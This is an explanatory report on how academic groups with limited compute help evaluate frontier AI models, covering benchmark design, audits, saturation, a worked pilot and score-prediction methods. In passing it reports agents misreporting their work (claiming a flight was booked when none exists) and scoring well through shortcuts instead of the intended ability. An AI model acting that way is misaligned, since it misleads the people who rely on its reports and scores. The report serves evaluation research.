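# How academic researchers with limited compute contribute to frontier AI evaluation

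## What small research groups contribute to testing frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. Large companies build nearly all of them, because training one takes more money and specialised chips than universities can usually gather. But a good deal of the testing happens outside the companies and laboratories that develop the models. University groups with a few chips and a modest budget write new tests, check the tests that others rely on, look for better ways to measure results, and repeat tests whose results a developer has announced.

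Most of this work centres on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. In older benchmarks, such as MMLU with its about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, a model answers short questions and a program checks the answers against a key. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models that act in many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. A single task may take an agent hours.

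### One task, from description to score

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the parts of such a test with an invented coding task. The agent has to fix a security flaw that lets people log in when they leave the password field empty. The task consists of this description, the code to repair and the conditions for success.

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on code, it needs a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. When the model outputs a request to open a file, the scaffold opens it and returns the contents. The model can then request a change, and the exchange continues until the model stops or the budget runs out. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the step-by-step record of it is a trajectory (Anthropic calls these a "trial" and a "transcript"). A separate program, the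 harness, runs the model on the whole benchmark. It starts the rollouts, stores the trajectories and adds up the results.

The grader determines whether an answer counts as correct. It can be a test program, an answer key, a person or another model. In the password example, two test programs try to log in, one with an empty password and one with no password, and the software must refuse both. Anthropic adds a second model that judges the quality of the code against written criteria, and a check that the security log records the blocked attempt. Good graders check what the agent did rather than what it reports, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

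The simplest score is the share of tasks solved, but even that requires a rule for repeated attempts, since the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Suppose an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, independently each time. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Pass^k, the chance that all of them succeed, is *p*^*k*. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%.

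A model's score also depends on elicitation, the effort to get its best performance. A better scaffold, more careful prompts or a longer reasoning budget can all raise the score, so two honest teams can publish different scores for the same model.

### Four kinds of contribution

New benchmarks are the most visible contribution a small group can make, and demand for them is steady. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. When the best models all score near the top, a benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them, so researchers need harder tasks. Universities are well placed to write these tasks because they employ experts in subjects such as chemistry, law and Icelandic grammar, and the work takes little computing. The difficulty is construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects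 the ability it is supposed to measure. If a model finds a shortcut that lets it score well without that ability, its score on a weak benchmark can look like a breakthrough.

Research groups with little compute can audit existing benchmarks for faults. Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the field's open models and data, collects several cases in its article *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). An agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. In a different audit, Kapoor and colleagues checked 17 agent benchmarks for held-out sets, which are tasks kept secret so that nobody can train on them or tune to them. Seven had none, and five more held out the wrong kind of tasks, so 12 of the 17 failed. This kind of audit depends more on reading than on compute. However, auditors need material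 to read, and Hugging Face complains that almost none of the task-by-task output from expensive tests is available for other teams to use.

Small research groups can improve measurement by getting more information, or more trustworthy information, from the same tasks. The project tinyBenchmarks cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that uses patterns of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Other work repeats tasks to show when agents are less reliable than a single run suggests. On τ-bench, performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Such findings can reach the people who write official guidance. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers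 sent their results on agent reliability to the US standards institute, NIST, while it was drafting guidance on benchmarks.

In an independent rerun, an outside group repeats a developer's test of a model and controls the settings itself. This is probably the hardest contribution to do well. If the rerun gives a lower score, the developer may have exaggerated, or the rerun may have used a worse scaffold. To tell which, the group needs the exact version of the model, the prompts and the number of attempts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and several leading companies no longer disclose even the size of their training data. Without access to that data, outsiders can find it very hard to rule out contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in the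 training data.

The four differ enough in what they require to affect which one a group chooses. The staff times below are rough because they can vary several-fold with the subject and the number of tasks.

| Contribution | Compute | Staff time | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark | Little to write it; a bill for each model tested | Months, mostly writing and checking tasks | Subject specialists, and a programmer for the graders | Several current models |
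| Audit | Almost none | Days for one suspect grader, months for a whole benchmark | Subject knowledge and the ability to read code | Tasks, answers and graders; trajectories if anyone kept them |
| Better measurement | Little where past results exist, much where the method needs repeated runs | Months | Statistics | Task-by-task results for many models |
| Independent rerun | The most of the four, if the tasks are long | Weeks, if the harness already works | Software engineering and elicitation | The same model version, scaffold and settings as in the original claim |

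Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors of papers on large general-purpose models. The median project had four contributors and lasted 123 days. The papers cover all kinds of research on these models, so the figures are only a rough guide to the size of a benchmark project.

### Running a model instead of training it

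Evaluation looked open to universities because it requires running a model, not training one. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model using an enormous body of text, and takes thousands of chips weeks or months. Running the finished model uses those numbers without changing them. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model. Testers can often reach a closed model through an API, which lets their programs send text to the developer's computers and receive replies, for a fee based on length. By Stanford HAI's count, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 this way. This access lets a student with a laptop test a model too large for any machine in the department.

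Testing a frontier model used to cost far less than training one. Hugging Face estimates that training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million. When a Stanford group released HELM, a large collection of question-and-answer tests, in 2022, API fees for testing one model on it ranged from $85 to $10,926. Much useful testing is still inexpensive compared with training. For example, NIST used only API access to apply a new statistical model to 22 frontier models on three popular benchmarks, and produced accuracy estimates and a clearer account of their uncertainty.

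Long agent tasks have weakened this advantage because each rollout involves many calls to the model. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts. Testing one agent once on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, can cost $2,829, and checking how reliable the score is means paying for each repeat run.

### The compute gap

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued in *Science* in 2023 that industry had come to dominate the ingredients of AI research. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* lists these as computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. Hugging Face repeats two figures from the *Science* paper, that industry's models were 29 times larger than academic ones in 2021 and that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004.

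The gap between industry and academia has since widened so much that comparing their models hardly makes sense. Stanford HAI counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025, five from joint teams of industry and academia, and one from academia alone, though the underlying list is selected by hand and does not claim to be complete. The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. Epoch AI also calculates from chip purchases that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025.

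Even the best-equipped university has a tiny share of the world's AI computing capacity. In the UT News press release *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025), the University of Texas at Austin claims the lead in academic computing. GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing, and the usual unit for counting them is the H100, an Nvidia model. If all 5,000 were H100s, they would make up about 0.03% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world.

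Individual researchers have access to little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The figures seem to come from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), which recruited respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so they may not be typical of academics in general. One respondent, a professor at a liberal arts college, had no cluster and relied on four gaming-grade GPUs in a desktop computer.

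Limited computing power holds back groups that want to test models less than total computing resources suggest, at least for published research. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) extracted hardware details from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 35.9% reported one or two and only 11.7% reported nine or more. A tenfold increase in reported computing power was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank, and including computing power in the statistical model barely improved its ability to explain differences in citations. Hao and colleagues found that institutions with more computing power tended, in their data, to produce more-cited work, but that only studies of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building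 a model, reported significantly more GPUs than other studies.

Both studies rely on the little that researchers chose to disclose. Only 38.5% of the papers that Chen and colleagues collected gave both the type and the number of GPUs. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with the first authors' own accounts and found that 46% of those authors had used more GPUs than the paper indicated. GPU counts also leave out the money a group spends on API calls, which is often the larger expense for an evaluation. A shortage of chips is therefore a poor reason for a small group to stay out of evaluation, though a shortage of money for long agent runs is a better one.

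### Who else tests frontier models

Developers do the most testing. They test models during training and again before release, and publish part of the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and risks. They also build benchmarks, such as OpenAI's PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. No outsider has comparable access to unfinished models or to complete records of the steps agents take during tests. The drawback is that developers are evaluating their own models.

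Governments have set up institutes to test frontier AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The institutes also work to set common practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance on automated benchmarks that the American institute, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, released for public comment. NIST has also launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

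Non-profit evaluators such as METR run long and expensive tests. METR's RE-Bench gives agents seven problems in AI research engineering and compares their results with 71 attempts by human experts, which is a lot of expert time for a university group to buy. Companies sell evaluations to businesses that want to know whether a model suits their purpose. The government network NAAIMES's guide for these and other third-party evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), warns that they "will often be resource constrained", so limited resources are not unique to universities.

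University groups usually produce public benchmarks. Other people can inspect at least some of the tasks, run any released model on them and dispute the results. This openness brings the risk of contamination, where the tasks end up in a model's training data, and it also means that the first scores often arrive after the model is in use. For a commissioned test, by contrast, the developer invites an evaluator to examine an unreleased model, under an agreement that may set the time available, the questions and what the evaluator can publish. The evaluator may get a version with its safeguards switched off, and the findings can still delay or change the release. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test and must take much of it on trust. Such work can come at short notice with strict secrecy rules, which suits an organisation with permanent staff better than a group whose members also teach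 and sit exams.

The two kinds of test share a lot of material. NAAIMES advises third-party evaluators to begin with a survey of public benchmarks, and points them to Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages that include many benchmarks. Evaluators can therefore use tasks written by a few doctoral students they have never met.

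## Choosing tasks that later models will still fail

Benchmarks that seemed very hard at launch have often lost most of their difficulty within two years. A group that spends six months writing tasks therefore has to predict what models will be able to do when it publishes and for some time afterward. The table shows how much the best score rose on three well-known tests.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score | Time between | Differences in the test |
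|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (repairs to real software) | 12.5%, May 2024 | 80.9%, February 2026 | 21 months | The later score is for a checked subset, SWE-bench Verified |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 | 14 months | 50 problems at first, 43 after corrections |
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 | 5 months | A second harness gave 99.9% |

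The two SWE-bench scores are not quite comparable. Konwinski's *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests* (2024) took the first from the public leaderboard for the original tasks. The second, from OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, is for a subset that OpenAI made because some of the original tasks were impossible to solve. FrontierMath Tier 4 changed too. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%, reported in QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), is on the corrected set. Epoch AI has declared the tier saturated.

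Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and another that condenses a long history so the model can continue. In one game, no frontier model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's. Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. EconoTimes reported both this score and the 99.9% in October 2026; the higher score comes from a harness adapted to the developer's own system. These scores may be out of date, since IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking from a Chinese technology site, lists GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 by the end of November.

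Low launch scores are so common that they are little help in predicting how long a benchmark will last. The best models also scored below 10% on ARC-AGI-2 and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, when those came out in early 2025. Some benchmarks do last longer. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says in an Epoch AI podcast that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted about two years from late 2023. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, saturated some mathematics benchmarks as soon as they arrived, but not GPQA. Burnham points to the effort that went into making GPQA, with many experts reviewing each question and specialists in one science trying the questions from another. Wei recalls in *Successful language model evals* that GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older collections of language tasks, saturated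 so quickly that people stopped using them.

### Four ways to leave the old recipe

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that benchmark builders have exhausted an old approach. They used text-only tasks that an expert could finish in several hours, that were easy to grade, and on which human experts still did better than models. Many science, mathematics and coding benchmarks of this kind have saturated. Epoch AI wants builders to drop at least one of these conditions, and accepts that the new benchmarks will usually take more time and money to build.

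Adding images is probably the easiest change. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA furniture kit, labelled them, and gave AI models the instruction manual. The models had to find the step that first used each part. In May 2026 the best model scored around 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI says one person can still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week, which suits a small group. These benchmarks may not stay difficult for long, though, because visual reasoning is improving rapidly from a lower base. ARC-AGI-3, arguably in the same category, lost most of its difficulty within months.

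Longer tasks are another option. Older tests of this kind filled a model's context window, the text it can take in at once, and required it to keep track of many details. Claude Mythos scored 80% on one of them, GraphWalks, when earlier models had scored less than 40%. Epoch AI sees more room for improvement in games such as *Magic: The Gathering*, where a long run of games could show whether a model learns from experience. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes a first attempt, EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a long campaign-style board game. The models play reasonably well from the start but have shown little or no improvement with practice.

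Making tasks longer has not, on its own, kept benchmarks hard for as long as their builders expected. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, designed MirrorCode to be very hard. A model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Before the benchmark was released, models had mastered many of the early tasks, including a program of about 16,000 lines that Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks. In the Epoch AI podcast, he suggests this is because the goal is so exact that a model can check its own progress and keep going. Long tasks may therefore stay hard for longer if their goals are vague.

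When a task has a vague goal, a program usually can't grade the answer. Epoch AI proposes using contests and professions where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human solutions. A model could also try to win a best-paper award at a conference or publish an article in a law review. Universities have plenty of people who are used to judging essays and theses, but they have to judge a new set of answers for each new model.

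Benchmarks can also pose problems that human experts have tried and failed to solve. FrontierMath: Open Problems collects such problems in mathematics, limited to those for which a program can check a proposed solution. Each contributor writes the checking program for their own problem, so a department could take part by contributing one good problem. Burnham says these are hard to find because few problems are unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. The results will not give a smooth curve of progress. If a model solves one problem out of a handful, the solution itself is more interesting than the percentage solved.

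### Scores without a ceiling

Some tasks stay useful after models have overtaken people because a better answer is always possible. AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up general-purpose numerical programs. If the original program takes ten seconds and the model's version takes two, the speed-up is a factor of five, and a later model can still score higher.

CodeClash has programs written by different models compete against each other. Its co-creator John Yang, a Stanford doctoral student who also helped make SWE-bench, says in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that it handles saturation better than his other benchmarks because one model can always write a better program than another. He concedes that fewer people have adopted CodeClash than ProgramBench, a later project in which models rebuild well-known software from scratch.

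Relative scores don't show how good the winner is. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, has the same problem. AI Engineer's coverage of a 2026 conference talk gives the example of two jokes, where one is less bad than the other but neither is worth using. Arena lets voters mark both answers as bad, and a competition between programs could include a fixed opponent to help show how good the winner is.

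Even when a benchmark has no maximum score, agents can score well by taking a shortcut. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one H100 chip to improve small language models. shash42's *What does your benchmark actually measure?* reports that the two best agents did this mostly by training the small models on worked answers from stronger models. Success with this method is a poor guide to whether AI can advance the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy from.

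### Betting on how people will use models

A group can also choose tasks that people will soon want models to do. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, draws on problems an experienced engineer would recognise. Bercovich writes in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task* that a failure should show something about the model, not just that the instructions were unclear. Outsiders can add tasks to Terminal-Bench, so a research group can show its work to developers without building a whole benchmark.

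Models' everyday failures are an easy source of such tasks. Carlini's *My benchmark for large language models* describes nearly 100 tests based on situations he met while using models as assistants. The programmer and blogger ezyang (2025) keeps a similar collection and adds a task only when a leading model has failed it. Saturation is welcome in a personal collection like this, because it means the models have become more useful to the person who keeps it. Burnham's rule for a public benchmark is only slightly stricter. A task can become a benchmark if somebody wants it done today and half a day of trying to get a model to do it fails.

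For the next few years, Epoch AI suggests testing fast and reliable computer use, and the ability to guide a less-skilled technician through repairing a factory machine. The repair task did not seem within reach in August 2026. If people do come to use AI for these tasks, developers will care about the results. But developers will probably work hardest on these tasks because customers will pay for them, so the benchmark may saturate sooner. SWE-bench tested work that people did come to use models for, and its top score rose from 12.5% to around 80% in under two years.

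### Press's five levels

Ofir Press, another of SWE-bench's creators, sorts benchmarks into five levels of difficulty. As Yang explained to Snorkel AI, people can do only the tasks at levels one to three. Yang puts ProgramBench at level four. People wrote the original programs, but no one could rebuild the video tool FFmpeg alone in a month. Level five is for things nobody has done, such as solving the remaining Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics.

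Level four is practical for benchmark builders because the original program shows what a correct answer looks like. The levels are less helpful for predicting how long models will keep failing a task, because they rank tasks by how hard people find them, and models find different tasks hard. Top models failed most of the furniture test, which needs no special training, but could do a programming job that might take an engineer weeks.

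At ProgramBench's launch, every frontier model scored 0%. About a week later GPT-5.5 solved one of the 200 tasks, a simple terminal animation, and Yang guessed that a model would reach 80% in a year or a year and a half. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the benchmark is unfair because the agent never sees the tests used to grade it. GPT-5.5's success shows that at least the easiest task is possible. The harder tasks may still be unfair, and if they are, a score of zero on them is not evidence that later models will fail for lack of ability.

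Press's post *How to Build Good Benchmarks*, as shash42 describes it, recommends making scores as low as possible at launch and leaves the danger of shortcuts to some extra guidelines near the end. shash42 thinks this order is wrong, and that a builder should first imagine a model that has trained on many similar tasks until it scores 90%, then ask what that model would still be unable to do. If it would still be unable to do most of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, the low launch score will not last, and later high scores will not mean much. This seems right, and the exercise requires no compute. It is also compatible with Press's advice, since a benchmark without shortcuts should stay hard for longer.

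### Lasting failures and passing oddities

Models make some strange mistakes that spread easily as examples but are a poor basis for a benchmark. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one question wrong from GSM8K, an old set of school mathematics problems, and that some models advise walking to a nearby car wash to have a car cleaned. People also fall for trick questions when they answer too quickly, and models' strange mistakes are getting harder to find. On SimpleBench, a systematic collection of such questions, models came close to the average human score within a year and a half. Epoch AI also suspects that models would notice many of these mistakes during a longer task.

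Konwinski's May 2024 list of skills in which models had not yet reached human level gives a rough idea of which weaknesses last. It included complex logical inference, tool use, long-term memory and learning how to learn. Agents now use tools well enough to make the SWE-bench tasks of that time look easy. More than two years after the list, models in Epoch AI's board-game test still showed little learning from repeated attempts. One game is weak evidence, but the failure persisted across a series of attempts, plausibly because the model's parameters do not change as it plays, so anything it learns has to fit into its notes and context.

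A failure is more likely to persist in later models if models from several developers share it, if it survives rewording and better settings, and if someone can explain it without referring to one particular model. The tripled ARC-AGI-3 score shows why settings matter. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored low in large part because of what the harness allowed it to remember, so a group that blamed poor reasoning would have been mostly wrong.

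### Where subject knowledge helps

University experts in law, medicine and the sciences can write questions and judge answers. GPQA depended on such expertise. A benchmark of legal argument would need lawyers as judges, because a programmer could not tell whether a model's argument would convince a court. Specialists also know which mistakes matter in practice, and their colleagues can check the questions.

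Epoch AI raises the possibility that developers of open-weight models concentrate their limited resources on a few central subjects, such as coding, and neglect many others that are economically valuable. If so, a specialised benchmark could reveal a gap between open-weight and closed models that general tests miss. A department of pharmacology or civil engineering could test this hypothesis with a modest number of questions.

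Less-used languages also seem an obvious choice, and university groups do work on them. Stanford's research centre CRFM runs HELM Arabic, a leaderboard for Arabic that takes 1,000 random questions from each part of its test collection. CRFM turned off the models' extended reasoning where possible and left out models that require it. The scores are useful for comparing models under those conditions, but less useful for finding out what the strongest models fail at in Arabic.

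Using a rare language does little on its own to keep a benchmark difficult for later models. On MirrorCode, models do nearly as well in a programming language with little training material as in a common one. Human languages may behave differently, but the result suggests that a benchmark in a rare language should test knowledge of the community that speaks it, such as the right tone for a letter to an authority. A translated English benchmark would probably saturate soon after the original.

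### A pilot with 30 tasks

Burnham recommends releasing a small sample as a trial before building the whole benchmark. In one hypothetical pilot, with invented numbers, a law faculty wants to test whether agents can search a large collection of court files and find every later ruling that weakens a given precedent.

1. The group writes about 30 tasks from the harder end of what it has planned. It keeps all of them, because dropping those that the newest model solves would make that model look worse than it is.
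2. It picks three successive models from one developer, released about six months apart, and runs them with the same harness. Each model gets three attempts at each task, and a task counts as solved if two succeed. That makes 270 rollouts. At the average cost on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a little under $2 each, the bill is about $500, though tasks that take hours can cost many times more.
3. Someone spends half a day trying to make the newest model succeed at the tasks it failed, with better prompts, tools and settings. ezyang notes that finding a version that passes also helps to uncover errors in the grader.
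4. A lawyer reads the remaining failures and writes down, for each, what the model could not do.

If the group finds a better setup in step 3, it reruns all three models with it. Suppose the models then solve 3, 6 and 11 of the 30 tasks, or 10%, 20% and 37%. A straight line through these percentages would reach 80% in a little over three more generations, about 20 months. But scores tend to rise slowly near 0% and 100% and faster in between. A common adjustment is to convert each score *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and draw the line through those.

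The log-odds of the three scores are −2.20, −1.39 and −0.55, an average rise of about 0.83 per generation. A score of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which is 1.93 above the newest model's. Dividing 1.93 by 0.83 gives about 2.3 generations, or 14 months. If the full benchmark takes six months to build, it will be useful for roughly eight months after launch.

The estimate is very rough, so the pilot is more useful for ruling out a bad idea than for showing that a good one will last. With 30 tasks, the newest model's 37% is compatible with a true success rate from about 22% to 54%. If the three results were independent, the 95% range for the slope would be about 0.1 to 1.5 per generation, and the time to reach 80% would range from under eight months to nearly eight years. Using the same tasks for all three models probably narrows these ranges, but a sudden advance like the one on ARC-AGI-3 could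 still invalidate the projection.

If all three scores are zero, the group can't tell how fast models are improving on the tasks. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, and the next model may do far better. The group should then add easier versions of the tasks until the newest model solves some, which also gives the final benchmark a range of difficulty. Scores that level off near the top also need care, because faulty tests may be partly responsible. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded after an analysis that faults in the tests were part of the reason.

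The law faculty should drop the idea if the newest model solves most of the tasks after half a day's effort, if models are projected to reach 80% before the benchmark can be built, or if the lawyer's notes show no common weakness behind the failures. If the model does solve most of the tasks, a short report is still worthwhile, because Burnham is right that even a benchmark saturated on release can establish what a model can do. If the group goes ahead, it can rerun the 30 tasks whenever a new model comes out, and stop before paying for several hundred more.

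## Predicting how models will do on tasks not yet run

The law faculty's group had to buy 270 rollouts to make its projection. Many predictions need no new runs, because developers and leaderboards have already published thousands of scores, and researchers can fit a statistical model to them on a laptop. Prediction is therefore one of the cheapest contributions a small group can make. A good prediction can save someone else the price of a test, and anyone who does run the test will see whether the prediction was wrong.

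### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which tinyBenchmarks used to shrink MMLU, predicts single answers with one formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is the question's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. If a question has *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 have a 27%, 50% and 73% chance of answering it correctly. With *a* = 3, their chances would be 5%, 50% and 95%, so the question would separate them much better. On the log-odds scale, which the pilot's projection uses, the formula is the straight line *a*(θ − *b*).

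Researchers estimate these numbers from a table of which models got which questions right. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make those results most probable. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. An ability of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the other values estimated from the same table.

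Suppose a new model answers 12 of 20 questions correctly, all with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. Its log-odds of success are ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, so its estimated ability is about 2.4. For a question with the same discrimination and a difficulty of 4, the formula predicts a 17% chance of success. With only 20 questions, the result is compatible with abilities from about 1.5 to 3.3, which correspond to an 8% to 33% chance of success on the harder question.

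The harder question's difficulty must be known, so other models must already have answered it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give this as the main reason most forms of item response theory can't predict results on new questions. They also object that the estimates depend on which models are in the table. The choice of models can also matter a lot in factor analysis, a related method that looks for the abilities behind a set of scores. One research team found three underlying abilities in 29 models, and another found a single dominant one in 591.

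### Using known scores to predict missing ones

In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced observational scaling laws, which predict scores on whole benchmarks. An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from training inputs, such as the amount of computing power, which outsiders often don't know for the leading models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how Ruan and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks and compressing each model's scores into a few numbers that stand for its capabilities. They then fitted an S-shaped curve linking those numbers to scores on more complex tasks. This predicted performance better than laws based on computing power or model size, even for some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly in larger models.

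Later work gives reasons for caution about observational laws, which rely on existing models that developers trained in different ways. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training, the tuning that follows pre-training, can change scores a lot even when pre-training compute stays the same. It also cites evidence that training on test tasks makes scores look more predictable but distorts comparisons between older and newer models.

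The S-shaped curve is a weakness too, because performance levels off on some tasks as models grow and gets worse on a few. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaced the fixed curve with a small neural network that learns from the accuracy of open models at earlier points in training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for logistic scaling laws.

A more recent method works with the incomplete scores that developers publish. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covered only 23% of the possible combinations. Their program, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores by adding four terms on a log-odds scale: an overall level, an adjustment for the model, an adjustment for the benchmark, and a term for how well the model and benchmark suit each other. To calculate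 the last term, the program multiplies each of two numbers for the model by the matching number for the benchmark and adds the results.

In an example with invented numbers that leaves out a rescaling step, the overall level is 0, a strong model adds 0.8, and a hard benchmark subtracts 1.0. The model's two numbers are 0.5 and −0.2, and the benchmark's are 0.6 and 1.0. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the products gives the final term, 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. The total is −0.1, which converts to a score of about 48%. To find all these numbers, the program solves for the models' values while holding the benchmarks' fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats.

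When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. If two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, it put them in the right order 92% of the time. The researchers have released the code and the table of scores, so other groups can start from both.

Predicting the scores of a newly released model is harder. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models, using only data from models released earlier and a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The last two figures are too low because each known score counts as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 21 published scores and ten are known, the median is the smallest error among the other 11. This barely affects the figure for one known score, so five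 to nine points is probably a better estimate of the error for a new model with a handful of scores.

Groups planning a new benchmark can also use BenchPress to check whether it adds anything to existing ones. They run the new benchmark on at least eight models, the minimum that Zeng and Papailiopoulos required, and see whether BenchPress could have predicted the scores from other benchmarks. If so, the new benchmark mostly ranks models as existing ones do, although it may still reveal useful failures. Scores that BenchPress couldn't have predicted may mean that the benchmark measures something different or is just noisy, and repeat runs help to tell which.

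*Signal and Noise* compared 30 benchmarks on 465 open-weight models and found that scaling-law predictions had smaller errors on benchmarks whose scores varied less between training steps. It also found that dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark made evaluations more reliable.

Past scores on very hard tasks may all be zero, as in a pilot that no model could solve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this problem by adding hints of varying strength, so that small models solve some of the tasks. It fits one formula to accuracy, hint level and training compute, then sets the hint level to zero to predict how larger models will do unaided. A university group could run the small models itself, but the formula needs each model's training compute, so it suits open model families better than closed frontier models.

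### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict answers to questions that no model had seen. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is (atypicality) and how much work it involves (volume). For example, ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one sum, but they need no better grasp of arithmetic. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

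A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Rating thousands of questions by hand would take too long, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o do it and checked a sample of 900 ratings against the consensus of five of the researchers. Agreement averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 normally counts as good. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 did almost as well, so a small group doesn't need a closed model.

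The researchers then ran 15 models on 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions where no other demand is rated higher than the one being measured. Unlike an ability score in item response theory, this figure depends only on that model's results, so it doesn't change when other models are added.

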